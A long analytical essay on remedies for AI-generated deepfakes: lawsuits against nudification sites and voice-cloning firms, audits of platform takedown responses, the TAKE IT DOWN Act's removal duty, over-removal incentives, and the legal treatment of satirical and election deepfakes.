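### San Francisco and the nudification sites

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that turn photographs of clothed women and girls into fake nudes. He used California's unfair competition law, which allows public lawyers to sue businesses that break other laws, in this case the bans on deepfake, revenge and child pornography. Because the city brought the case, no victim had to come forward as the claimant or pay a lawyer.

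On 30 May 2025 a court approved a settlement with Briver LLC, which had allegedly run two of the sites. The company accepted a permanent ban on running such websites and agreed to pay $100,000 in civil penalties, which went to the city rather than to the women in the pictures. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), some domain registrars, the companies that manage web addresses, helped take sites down.

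By Chiu's count in February 2026, eleven sites had shut down, at least in California; two defendants had settled; and the city expected to win default judgments against at least three more (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). A foreign owner who never appears in court may never pay such a judgment, but the city could still use it to press web hosts and payment companies to cut the site off, as Fortune (2024) explained when the case began. The lawsuit closed some sites, but nudifiers still drew millions of visits a month in late 2026.

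| Case | Legal basis | Time taken | Money or order | What happened to the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehrman and Sage, New York | State likeness, consumer and contract law | Two years, then bankruptcy | Nothing so far | Lovo says it removed them; the actors disagree |
| Yin, Beijing | Voice right in the Civil Code | Judgment in April 2024 | 250,000 yuan and an apology | Products gone before judgment |
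| Lehmann, Berlin | Personality right and unjust enrichment | Almost 23 months from the first letter | €4,000, plus €1,155.80 in lawyer's costs | YouTuber promised to stop within about five weeks |
| Tsuda, Tokyo | Right of publicity | Judgment in September 2026 | Nothing | Gone before judgment |
| Delhi suits | Personality rights and passing off | At most 23 days to an interim order in Nandan's case | Injunction, no damages | Platforms remove listed links; new ones may need another request |
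| Isbell and others v. Suno, Massachusetts | State rights of publicity | Pending since August 2026 | Nothing so far | No order |
| San Francisco v. nudification sites | Unfair competition law | Nine months to the first settlement | $100,000 to the city from Briver | 11 sites shut, at least in California |

### Who sues

In January 2024 the estate of the comedian George Carlin sued the makers of an AI comedy special. It settled within three months, after they agreed to take the special down. In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the operator of the nudification app ClothOff, with help from a Yale Law School clinic.

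The Suno and Presley suits, the three foreign judgments, Lovo and the eight named Delhi claimants bring the total to 16 suits by depicted people or their heirs. In 13 of them the claimants had a public following, though Nandan's was modest. Lehrman, Sage and Yin were working professionals whose names most listeners would not know, and only the teenager was a private individual.

The count somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because journalists and law firms write about famous claimants, and courts often withhold the names of children and victims of sexual abuse. But the near absence of private claimants is striking given the scale of the problem. Mantzarlis cites a UNICEF survey's estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries were targeted with deepfake nudes.

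Published cases also leave out disputes that end early. If the YouTuber had paid Lehmann €4,000 in 2023, there would be no Berlin judgment. The law may work better than published cases suggest, if a warning letter is often enough to get a fake removed, or worse, if most victims give up before they find a lawyer. Judgments alone can't show how often victims succeed, because they mostly come from cases in which the defendant refused to pay and the claimant could afford to go on.

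### Why most victims do not sue

A victim first has to find someone to sue. When San Francisco filed its case, it did not know who owned many of the sites, according to Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024). It took about seven months to name more of the owners. San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* still lists 50 unnamed "Does" beside ten named defendants. Eighteen months after the suit began, the city was still trying to serve papers on one of the people it had identified. Lehmann probably had it easier, because his opponent ran an online shop, and German law requires such shops to name their operator.

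Then the victim has to connect the fake to the defendant. Chiu told Mantzarlis that it is "almost impossible to determine what website generated the images", which is one reason individual victims have rarely won anything from nudification sites. The Lovo actors were unusually lucky with their evidence. The podcast's producers confirmed that they had used Lovo, and Lovo admitted in a letter that it had made the two voices from the Fiverr recordings. Even so, Oetken dismissed their copyright claim about training because they had not explained what training involved. He acknowledged that a closed system is hard to describe from outside, and allowed them to try again.

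A likeness claim avoids some of this difficulty because it depends mainly on whether people recognise the voice or face, not on which files went into the model. Lehmann sued the man who published the videos, not the AI company, and never had to show how the software had learned his voice. A victim who wants the tool itself withdrawn cannot avoid the issue this way.

Cost rules out many of the remaining cases. In Berlin, the lawyer's letters alone cost more than a quarter of what Lehmann won, although he recovered the expense. In Germany the loser usually pays the winner's legal costs, but in the US each side normally pays its own lawyers unless a statute provides otherwise. A class action spreads the cost over many claimants, which suits voice actors whom one company copied in the same way, but not a schoolgirl whose classmate made a single picture of her. Five lawyers appeared for Joshi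 in Delhi, which few private victims could afford.

A claimant who overcomes all these obstacles may still find that the defendant cannot pay. Lovo's bankruptcy petition listed $245,224 in assets and $17,788 in liabilities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities evidently don't include a realistic sum for the actors' claims. Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reports that the court listed the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, which means creditors should expect little or nothing. Lovo had advertised that it built its software from thousands of voices. If 1,000 of those speakers proved claims and split all the assets equally, each would get about $245, less than Lovo paid Sage for her recordings.

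## What happens when victims report fakes to platforms?

Reporting a fake costs much less than suing over it, so it is the only remedy most victims will ever try. Unlike courts, which publish their judgments, platforms decide reports in private, and few outsiders have tested how they respond. In the best test so far, researchers sent a platform two kinds of report about the same pictures, one based on copyright law and the other on the platform's own rules.

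### An experiment on X

For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues used AI to make nude pictures of five fictional women. They opened ten accounts on X and posted all five pictures from each, 50 posts in total. They waited at least ten days, partly to see whether X would remove anything unprompted. Then, posing as the women, they reported 25 posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity, stating that they were the woman pictured and had not consented to the posting. About a week later they reported the other 25 through X's copyright form, stating that they owned the copyright.

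X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, in an average of 20.3 hours. It removed none of the 25 in the nudity group during the three weeks that the researchers watched. X also temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted the pictures in the copyright group. It did nothing to the five accounts in the nudity group, although its policy called for immediately and permanently suspending anyone who originally posts such material.

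X handled the copyright reports in batches and removed all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the effective sample may be only about five separate decisions in each group. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the result. If the type of report made no difference and X removed five of the ten batches at random, the probability that all five would be copyright batches is 1 in 252.

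The experiment can't isolate the effect of the law, though, because the forms also differed in other ways. X's nudity form required official identification and its copyright form did not, so if X's staff checked identities, nudity reports from invented women were more likely to fail. The copyright form asked for a street address, a link to the original picture and a legal declaration. A brief copyright message also failed in a trial run, and the researchers had to write a longer one. The law is still the most plausible explanation, because X risked damages if it ignored a copyright notice, while ignoring a nudity report in 2024 had almost no consequences for it.

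The copyright notices worked, but a real victim can honestly file one only if the fake reuses a photograph she owns. The researchers' notices were probably invalid, because US law does not recognise copyright in a picture that AI generated without a human author, yet X acted on them. X also gives the name and address in a copyright notice to the person who posted the picture.

The researchers invented the women to avoid using a real victim's pictures. They checked each face with facial-recognition software and several reverse-image searches, and used only those that matched nobody. They chose X over Reddit because unpaid volunteers on Reddit would have had to look at the pictures. They didn't promote the posts, which drew about eight views each. Their university's review board classified the study as "not regulated" because it involved no human subjects, which the researchers took as a sign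 that such boards give too little ethical guidance.

These precautions also limit the results. X might respond differently to a picture that thousands of people have seen or that comes from an established account. All five invented women were young and white, and the 2024 audit covered only one platform, before the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Nobody appears to have repeated the audit, and *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a November 2026 study of sexual fakes on X, still cites it as evidence of how the platform handles reports.

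The study would be awkward to repeat under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act protects identifiable people, so a platform could properly refuse a request made on behalf of an invented woman. A volunteer who had agreed to appear in the pictures could not truthfully declare them non-consensual. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what platforms and regulators choose to publish.

### Copyright notices on other websites

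Copyright notices work much less well across the web as a whole. In *A Law of One's Own*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) automatically checked whether the 70,502 web pages listed in 1,564 copyright complaints about intimate images were still online. The first version of the paper, from September 2024, reports that websites removed only 4% of the pages within 48 hours of the complaint and fewer than half within 60 days. Google removed pages from its search results slightly faster.

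Most of these complaints came from performers whose commercial videos had been copied, so the figures may not apply exactly to deepfakes. The researchers also found that smaller websites, not the large platforms, accounted for most of the material reported in complaints going back to 2012.

*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes the lead researcher of the X experiment as concluding that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The wider data suggest more narrowly that legal pressure works on companies with American lawyers, advertisers and assets. A small site that doesn't expect to be sued can ignore a copyright notice, and it could ignore a 48-hour deadline for the same reason.

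### What reporting is like

Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 American adults who had reported intimate images of themselves. To report the images, they had to revisit the abusive material and fit what had happened into a platform's narrow categories. Platforms often disputed their complaints, stopped responding or even penalised the person reporting. Many of the interviewees eventually left platforms they had relied on for friends and safety.

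The interviews involved only thirteen volunteers, so they cannot show how common these experiences are, and they took place in 2025, before the 48-hour duty began. But they help explain why a platform may have far more victims than reports. Figures based on reports leave out people who gave up halfway through a form and people who never found the fake.

### Since the 48-hour rule began

Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 apps and platforms in the week before the rule took effect on 19 May 2026. The reviewers found a way to report an intimate deepfake on all of them except Apple's App Store. On X, users could choose an option that named the Act. On Bluesky, they had to log in and look under "Adult content", which is a problem for victims without an account.

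The reviewers tested only the forms, not whether anyone acted on them. Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that advertisements for paid services can push the free forms down the search results, which makes them harder for victims to find. Paid help can also harm victims. In October the FTC (2026) sued the operator of a service for victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images. It accused the operator of misleading customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks, and a court temporarily halted the business.

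That case did not involve a platform's duty to remove images. The closest the FTC has publicly come to enforcing that duty is sending warnings. MLex's *US FTC warns companies about compliance with TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) reports that, on about the first day of enforcement, the FTC wrote to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools. The FTC told them its letter was not a formal finding that they had broken the law.

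In September the FTC was still explaining how to complain about a platform that misses the deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). As of early December, it does not appear to have published the number of complaints or brought a case against a platform. Six months is not long for a federal investigation, so this is equally consistent with good compliance, slow investigations or weak enforcement. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that she expected uneven enforcement, with few consequences for companies close to the Trump administration, particularly X.

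The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they respond. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged companies, on the day the duty began, to add these numbers to their transparency reports. Until they do, the public must rely mostly on the companies' own assurances. For example, Cindy Southworth, Meta's head of women's safety, told Indicator that the company had already been complying for several months.

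### Sites that host fakes on purpose

Some sites exist to share this material. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied activity on the anonymous forum 4chan and two other sites before and after two events in spring 2025. They left the two other sites unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. On 28 April, the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A week later, MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a company it depended on stopped providing service.

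The researchers used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the two events. For each site, they combined other pornographic sections into a weighted average that had closely followed the deepfake section before the events. Any later gap between the average and the deepfake section is an estimate of the events' effect. On all three sites, deepfake activity stayed at or above the average. The researchers also found no evidence that the sites were taking material down.

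The study does not test the 48-hour rule, because its data stop in September 2025, more than seven months before platforms had to comply. It also cannot separate the effect of the new law from that of MrDeepfakes closing, which would have sent users elsewhere regardless of the law. On one forum the increase began before either event. One of the other counts includes everything tagged "AI-generated", and some of that may show people who don't exist. Despite these limits, the study shows that the prospect of a federal law did not visibly deter people on these sites. MrDeepfakes was also not the largest hub. It had about 49,000 posts, compared with 104,000 and 359,000 in the relevant sections of the two unnamed forums.

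### Evidence from Europe and Australia

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires all but small companies to publish, at least yearly, how many notices they received for each type of alleged illegal content, what they did about them and the median time they took to act. The median covers only notices the company acted on, so a company can look fast while rejecting most notices.

According to the European Commission, independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, so this figure is not the error rate for all platform decisions. The disputes also cover every kind of content, and include complaints from uploaders as well as from people who wanted something removed.

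Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, takes up individual complaints about intimate images and can order a site or a user to remove them, usually within 24 hours. It has put its success rate at around 90%, far above the 4% that websites managed for copyright complaints in 48 hours, though the regulator counts only cases it has taken up and allows more time. It can also go to court. In 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of prominent Australian women on MrDeepfakes, nearly two years after the regulator sued him.

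### Scam advertisements and cloned voices

No comparable experiment appears to exist for scam advertisements or voice clones. The closest evidence on scams comes from the internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. The staff hoped to reduce that share to 75%. The estimate covers messages, not advertisements, and is now three years old, but the staff who made it could see both the reports and their outcomes, which outsiders can't.

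Researchers could test how Meta responds to reports of scam advertisements without making any fakes. They could find suspicious advertisements in its public Ad Library, report them and record how long each stayed online. In September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for public comments on whether to change its rule against impersonating businesses and government, partly because platforms' systems for optimising advertisements may help impostors find victims.

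The main figure on cloned performances is Sony Music's count of its takedown requests, which doesn't include their outcomes. Phone calls that use a cloned voice leave even less to measure, because a parent who answers one has no post to report.

### How to read a removal rate

| What somebody reported | Time allowed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 fake nudes on X, as copyright infringement | 25 hours | 100% |
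| 25 fake nudes on X, as non-consensual nudity | 3 weeks | 0% |
| 70,502 web pages, as copyright infringement | 48 hours | 4% |
| The same web pages | 60 days | Under 50% |
| Cases that Australia's regulator took up | Not fixed | About 90% |

These figures can all be right, because each divides the number of removals by something different. A company can avoid choosing a denominator by publishing only the number of removals. Candid.Technology's *DMCA flags lead to quicker removal of non-consensual adult images on X* gives X's own figure of over 150,000 removed posts in the first half of 2024. That would be about 94% of what X should have removed if users had sent 160,000 valid reports, but only 10% if they had sent 1.5 million. X could have removed all of those posts and still ignored all 25 nudity reports in the experiment.

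Average removal times can also mislead, because they leave out posts that stay online. If X had published an average for the 50 pictures in the experiment, it would have been about 20 hours, even though half of the pictures never came down. A better measure is the share of all valid reports that lead to removal within a fixed period, such as 48 hours. In the experiment, that share was 50%.

A platform's removal rate also depends on whether it counts pictures or people. If it removes nine of the ten copies that a schoolgirl reports, it has removed 90% of the pictures, but her classmates can still find the remaining copy.

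### How many people see a fake before it comes down?

The harm also depends on how many people see a fake before a platform removes it. If the number of new views halves every day, a fake gets 1 − (1/2)^*t* of its potential total views in the first *t* days, or 50% after one day and 75% after two. A platform that removes the fake 48 hours after it goes up would therefore prevent only a quarter of the views.

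Legal deadlines start when the victim reports the fake, however, so the next table keeps the same assumption and adds the delay before that report. It compares a two-hour limit like India's, the roughly 20 hours X took to handle copyright reports, and the 48-hour limit in the US and the UK.

| Victim reports the fake | Views before removal, if the platform takes 2 hours | 20 hours | 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
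| Immediately | 6% | 44% | 75% |
| After 1 day | 53% | 72% | 88% |
| After 3 days | 88% | 93% | 97% |

A very short removal deadline helps a lot if the victim reports the fake at once, but much less if she finds out three days later. By then the fake has had 87.5% of its views, and cutting the deadline from 48 hours to two prevents only about another 9% of them. Earlier discovery would help her more, which is an argument for the face-matching tools some platforms offer, even though they need biometric data.

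Real views do not halve at such a regular rate. If they halved every 12 hours, a fake reported immediately would get 94% of its views before the 48-hour limit. If they halved every three days, it would get only 37%. Research cited in Li and colleagues' study of X found that popular hashtags lose attention after about 17 hours, which suggests that the one-day assumption is not too pessimistic for social media. A video that people find through search, or a picture on a pornography site, may keep getting views for years, so removing it late is still worthwhile.

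Total views also don't show who the viewers are. Two hundred views within one school may hurt a girl more than 20,000 views from strangers. For a scam advertisement, what matters is how many people send money, and for a fake about an election, how many see it before they vote.

### Copies

The time to removal starts again with each new copy. Suppose a platform removes a fake after 48 hours, when the fake has had 75% of the views it would otherwise get, but an equally popular copy stays up on another site because nobody reports it. Together, the two posts get 87.5% of the views they would have had without any removal, even though the platform removed every post that people reported.

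In trial runs before their main experiment, Li and colleagues posted the same picture twice on X and sent a copyright report about one copy. X left the other copy up, even when the same account had posted both. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires only the platform that received the request to look for identical copies. The lead researcher told Hindi that victims still have to search for, document and report the images, then start again when they reappear on a new site.

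StopNCII, a free service for adults, reduces some of that work. A victim selects the image on her own phone or computer, which calculates a digital fingerprint, and only the fingerprint leaves the device. Participating companies compare it with what their users post and can block a match before anyone sees it. In *The Take It Down Act Comes into Force* (2026), SWGfL, the British charity that runs StopNCII, welcomes the American law as a milestone, but the service still relies on companies that join voluntarily.

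A victim needs a copy of the fake to create a fingerprint of it, and she may not have one if she has only heard about the fake from a friend. Edited copies and new fakes can also escape matching, and sites that have not joined the service don't check uploads against its fingerprints. The number of fingerprints that a service like StopNCII holds is therefore a poor measure of the protection it gives. A better measure would be how many uploads the participating companies blocked and how many copies still got through.

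## When do these laws suppress lawful speech?

A platform can ignore valid reports and still delete posts it should have left up. In a 2024 experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues, X ignored reports of non-consensual nudity but removed fake nudes in response to copyright notices that were probably invalid. Few people would object to those removals, but X would probably also have removed a parody reported in the same way.

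In a likeness case, a judge usually hears the speaker before ruling, so the main threats to lawful speech are an overly broad right and the cost of defending a lawsuit. Under a removal duty, a company decides within hours and rarely hears from the speaker first. A removal duty can therefore lead platforms to delete satire even when the statute has a broad exception for it.

Suppose a resident makes a realistic AI video in which the town's mayor stands at her usual lectern and announces that the potholes are now protected heritage sites. The mayor never said this, but she did cut the road budget. The resident doesn't label the video, and a few viewers believe it.

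### How American judges test a likeness claim

In 1972 a television reporter in Ohio filmed the entire 15-second act of Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball who had asked him not to, and the station showed it on the news. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977) that the First Amendment did not excuse the station. The majority reasoned that people who can see the whole act at home have less reason to pay for it, and compared Zacchini's right to copyright, which also rewards performers for their effort. That reasoning does not help the mayor, because she does not sell tickets to her press conferences and the resident did not copy one.

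California's Supreme Court set a more general test in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), about an artist who sold T-shirts printed with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The court asked whether he had added enough creative material to make the likeness more than an imitation. He lost because his drawing was skilful but literal. Two years later the same court protected a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into villains who were half human and half worm.

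In *Hart v. Electronic Arts* (2013), the Third Circuit applied this "transformative use" test to a video game. Ryan Hart had been a quarterback at Rutgers University, and the game included a player with his height, weight, shirt number and wristband. The court ruled for Hart, two to one, because the digital player played college football in a stadium, as Hart had. Users' ability to alter the player's appearance did not change the result.

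The test works badly for realistic satire. The joke depends on the digital mayor looking and acting like the real one, so a judge who considers only the likeness will see a copy and miss that the resident wrote the script. The dissenting judge in *Hart* wanted courts to consider the whole work. The mayor would still lose in most states, whose likeness laws cover mainly commercial uses. But Tennessee and Illinois have dropped that limit, so satirists there depend more on the statutes' exceptions and on the First Amendment.

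Strict scrutiny protects speakers more. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts presume that it is unconstitutional unless the government proves that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The Ninth Circuit applied this test in *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), in which an army bomb-disposal expert claimed that the film *The Hurt Locker* was based on him. The court held that California had no compelling interest in letting him stop the film because, unlike Zacchini, he had never tried to earn money from his identity. Most mayors haven't either, so they are in much the same position.

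She could instead sue over the false impression, but *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) limits such claims. The magazine had printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a public figure cannot recover damages for the distress a parody causes unless the parody contains a false statement of fact and the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The maker of a deepfake knows it is false, so her case would depend on whether reasonable viewers would take the pothole announcement as fact, and on whether believing it would harm her.

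### The European balance

The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life in Article 8 and free expression in Article 10, and neither takes priority. The European Court of Human Rights worked out how to balance them in cases brought by Princess Caroline of Monaco, whose married name is von Hannover, over pictures in German magazines. In 2004 it ruled for her because photographs of her shopping and cycling added nothing to public debate. In *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (2012) it ruled against her over a picture from a skiing holiday, which a magazine had printed with an article on the illness of her father, the reigning prince.

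The 2012 judgment lists the factors national courts should consider: whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest, how well known the person is and what the report is about, how the person has dealt with the press before, the form and consequences of the publication, and how the photographer got the picture. The mayor is a public official and road spending is a public question, so the first two factors favour the resident. The last hardly applies, because there was no photographer. The consequences would matter most, and a court would ask how many people the clip fooled and what they did as a result.

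The Strasbourg court has also been generous to satire. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), it found that Austria had violated Article 10 by banning the exhibition of a painting that showed politicians in sexual acts, their heads taken from newspaper photographs. But the court relied on the painting being plainly a caricature, an advantage that a realistic video lacks.

The resident would probably win on either continent, though the American rules would let the resident's lawyer predict that more confidently. European judges can choose from more remedies, and could let the clip stay up only if it carries a label. A single factor, such as a few hundred angry calls to the town hall, could also change the result in Europe.

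### Why a removal duty deletes too much

Suppose a reported post earns a platform $1, and leaving it up would cost the platform $25,000 if the post turned out to be unlawful. The NO FAKES Act sets that fixed sum for a service that tried to comply. The platform saves money by removing any post with more than a 1 in 25,000 (0.004%) chance of being unlawful. If only one wronged person in a hundred sued, the threshold would rise to 0.4%, so the platform would still gain by removing posts it was 99% sure were lawful. Reviewing the post first wouldn't save money, because a few minutes of an employee's time cost more than the post earns.

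If wrongly removing a post hurt a platform as much as wrongly leaving one up, the platform would remove posts only when they were at least about 50% likely to be unlawful, and it would have a reason to review them carefully. Users who leave over unfair removals create some of this pressure, but mostly when the removals affect popular accounts.

The best-known evidence that takedown laws can suppress lawful speech comes from copyright. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% of the requests targeted material that clearly did not match the copyrighted work. In all, 28% raised some question about their validity, including requests that ignored a possible fair use. These figures count faulty requests, not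 wrongful removals, and nearly all the faulty requests came from automated senders. A person reporting a fake of herself is less likely to identify the wrong file, but she may well be wrong about the law.

YouTube reported that in the first half of 2021, more than 8% of the videos people asked it to remove through its public web form were the subject of abusive requests, over 30 times the rate for the tools it reserves for trusted rights holders. Any public form for reporting deepfakes will attract similar misuse. In the same period, uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of the claims made by YouTube's automated matching system, but they won about 60% of those disputes. The low dispute rate could mean that most claims were correct or that most uploaders did not bother to object.

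In *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examined comments deleted from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Depending on the country and platform, between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were legal. Much of this was probably ordinary moderation, since companies may set stricter rules than the law does, and page owners delete comments too. The study can't show how much lawful speech was deleted because of the threat of fines.

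France's Constitutional Council accepted the argument about incentives without such data. In June 2020 it struck down a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal hate speech and sexual content, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each failure. Platforms had to judge each report themselves, without a court and with little time to consider context. The council concluded that the law could only encourage them to remove whatever people reported, lawful or not. India's impersonation rule also makes platforms judge reports without a court, and it gives them only two hours, although they risk losing their immunity rather than a fixed fine.

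### Intimate images without a counter-notice

The TAKE IT DOWN Act penalises platforms for leaving a reported picture up but not for removing a lawful one in good faith, and it gives uploaders no counter-notice process. Given the arithmetic above, a platform has an incentive to remove nearly everything people report, including things that are not intimate images.

These laws are likely to suppress lawful speech by adults who publish sexual material of themselves, sex educators, artists who work with nudity, and people who share news photographs. The removal duty has no exception for matters of public concern, so a social network could have to remove a photograph of guards abusing naked prisoners if an identifiable prisoner asked. Critics also fear that powerful people will report pictures that merely embarrass them. President Trump encouraged that fear in a March 2025 speech to Congress,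 when he said he would use the bill for himself too because nobody was treated worse online.

Defenders answer that the category is narrow, that few people have a good reason to publish such a picture without consent, and that every extra hour online does irreversible harm. A counter-notice process copied from copyright law would also be cruel, because a schoolgirl would have to sue her classmate within about two weeks to keep a fake nude of herself offline.

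Courts have been sympathetic to laws against sharing intimate images without consent. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and still upheld the state's ban, because the harm was severe and the offence was narrow. But that case concerned a crime that prosecutors had to prove, so it does not settle whether Congress may make a company remove a picture based on an unsworn request.

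The defenders' point about speed justifies removing the picture first, but not denying the uploader an appeal afterwards. The act could keep the picture offline while an employee considered the objection, much as the EU's Digital Services Act does. With an appeal, an adult performer whose videos a stalker had reported could prove within minutes that she was the person in them. Congress didn't provide for an appeal, and nobody has published figures on how many removal requests since May have been false.

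### Two states' laws on election fakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes conservative videos online, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which Kamala Harris's cloned voice described her as a "diversity hire". He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without the label, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that such videos should be illegal. In September Newsom signed AB 2839, which let people sue over "materially deceptive" election content in the months around a vote, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content when someone reported it.

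Kohls sued the day Newsom signed California's election deepfake laws. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of one of them, AB 2839, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law covered content "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, whereas defamation law requires a false statement of fact that does damage. It let almost anyone who received the content sue. Parody was exempt only if it carried a label at least as large as the biggest text in the video, and on Kohls's video that label would have filled the screen.

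Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025, AB 2839 because it failed strict scrutiny and AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal immunity for services that host other people's posts. The Section 230 conflict meant he did not have to decide whether a state may ever require platforms to remove election deepfakes. Congress can overcome the AB 2655 ruling more easily than another state can, because Congress can create an exception to its own statute.

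Minnesota made it a crime to share a realistic deepfake before an election without the depicted person's consent and with the aim of hurting a candidate or influencing the result. Kohls sued there too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend the law. She found that Kohls faced no real risk of prosecution, because nobody would mistake his labelled parodies for real footage, and that Franson had waited too long to claim urgency. Neither finding settles whether the law is constitutional. X Corp. challenged its constitutionality in a separate suit in April 2025, arguing that a platform facing criminal penalties would have to delete any political video it was unsure about.

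Judges in both states treated clearly labelled parody as safe or as deserving protection, and neither ruling approved a general ban on deceptive political video. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), about a man who falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor, the Supreme Court refused to let the government punish a statement merely because it is false. A narrower law might survive, because the court said in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. A replica of an official giving the wrong polling date fits that description. The fake bulletin announcing Catherine Connolly's withdrawal comes close, because it told people that a vote for her would be wasted, but the pothole video does not.

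### The argument over the NO FAKES Act

Senator Ted Cruz blocked the NO FAKES Act in September 2026 partly because of its possible effect on satire. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* identifies Cruz as the author of that law. Yet it has fewer protections for speakers than the bill he blocked. The positions are compatible if the concern is how much lawful speech each law can reach, because many people have a legitimate reason to publish a fake speech by a politician but few have one to publish a fake nude of somebody else.

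Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) also records doubts from the Republicans Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt and the Democrat Alex Padilla, though all three let the bill pass committee by voice vote. Lee warned against inadvertently chilling speech. Padilla thought the text was much improved but wanted its obligations to better suit music services, game developers and small platforms.

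The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and other groups wrote to oppose the No FAKES Act. CyberScoop's *Congress tees up No FAKES Act, aiming at AI-generated deepfakes* reports their main objection, that the bill creates a "heckler's veto" by letting people silence a speaker by complaining. EFF adds that the bill does not protect a platform's own judgement. This is nearly right, because the bill gives some relief for reasonable mistakes but not to a platform that took a clip for parody. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) argues more broadly against laws on AI speech, saying that the First Amendment protects expression whatever tool people use to make it, and that fraud and defamation law already deal with much of the harm.

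The coalition cites the AI picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, which went viral in 2023. According to CyberScoop, the groups say the bill would make the picture illegal to post until nearly 2100. Francis died in April 2025 and the right can last up to 70 years after death, so it would expire by 2095, or earlier if his heirs stopped renewing it.

The example raises a stronger concern about whether an exception would apply. The bill text that the U.S. Congress published in June excludes satire, parody and commentary only if they are "bona fide" and the use also fits "the public interest". The man who made the picture said he just thought it would be funny. The picture criticises nobody, and a court that applied both conditions strictly might decide that a joke without a target is not satire. Judges would then have to assess the merit of jokes, which American courts usually try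 to avoid.

Senator Marsha Blackburn replied at the committee meeting that creators need a national standard because people are making harmful replicas of them without permission. She also presented the bill as part of a single American rulebook for AI, according to Roll Call. Her office's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026) stresses scammers and online predators. Her co-sponsor Chris Coons answered the speech objection more directly, citing the bill's protection for parody, satire, documentaries, biographical films and news, its counter-notice provision, and its exemption for research libraries and archives.

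In its *Fact Check* (2026), the Council for Innovation Promotion, which campaigns for stronger intellectual property rights, calls the fear of over-removal speculation and cites the penalty for false notices. It was defending the 2025 version of the bill, which set that penalty at $5,000. The sponsors strengthened this safeguard in the 2026 text by raising the penalty to $25,000.

The penalty deters liars, but most unjustified complaints will come from people who are sincerely offended. Suppose the mayor considers the pothole clip, honestly decides that it is a lie and not satire, and sends a notice. She owes nothing, even if no reasonable person would agree with her. A coalition letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2025) objects that neither the notice nor the complainant's review has to be objectively reasonable, and the 2026 text still asks only for good faith.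 Copyright law shows how little good faith requires. In 2007, Universal Music had a mother's 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song removed. The Ninth Circuit later held that the company should have considered fair use before complaining, but that a sincere belief that the use was not fair would be enough, even if unreasonable.

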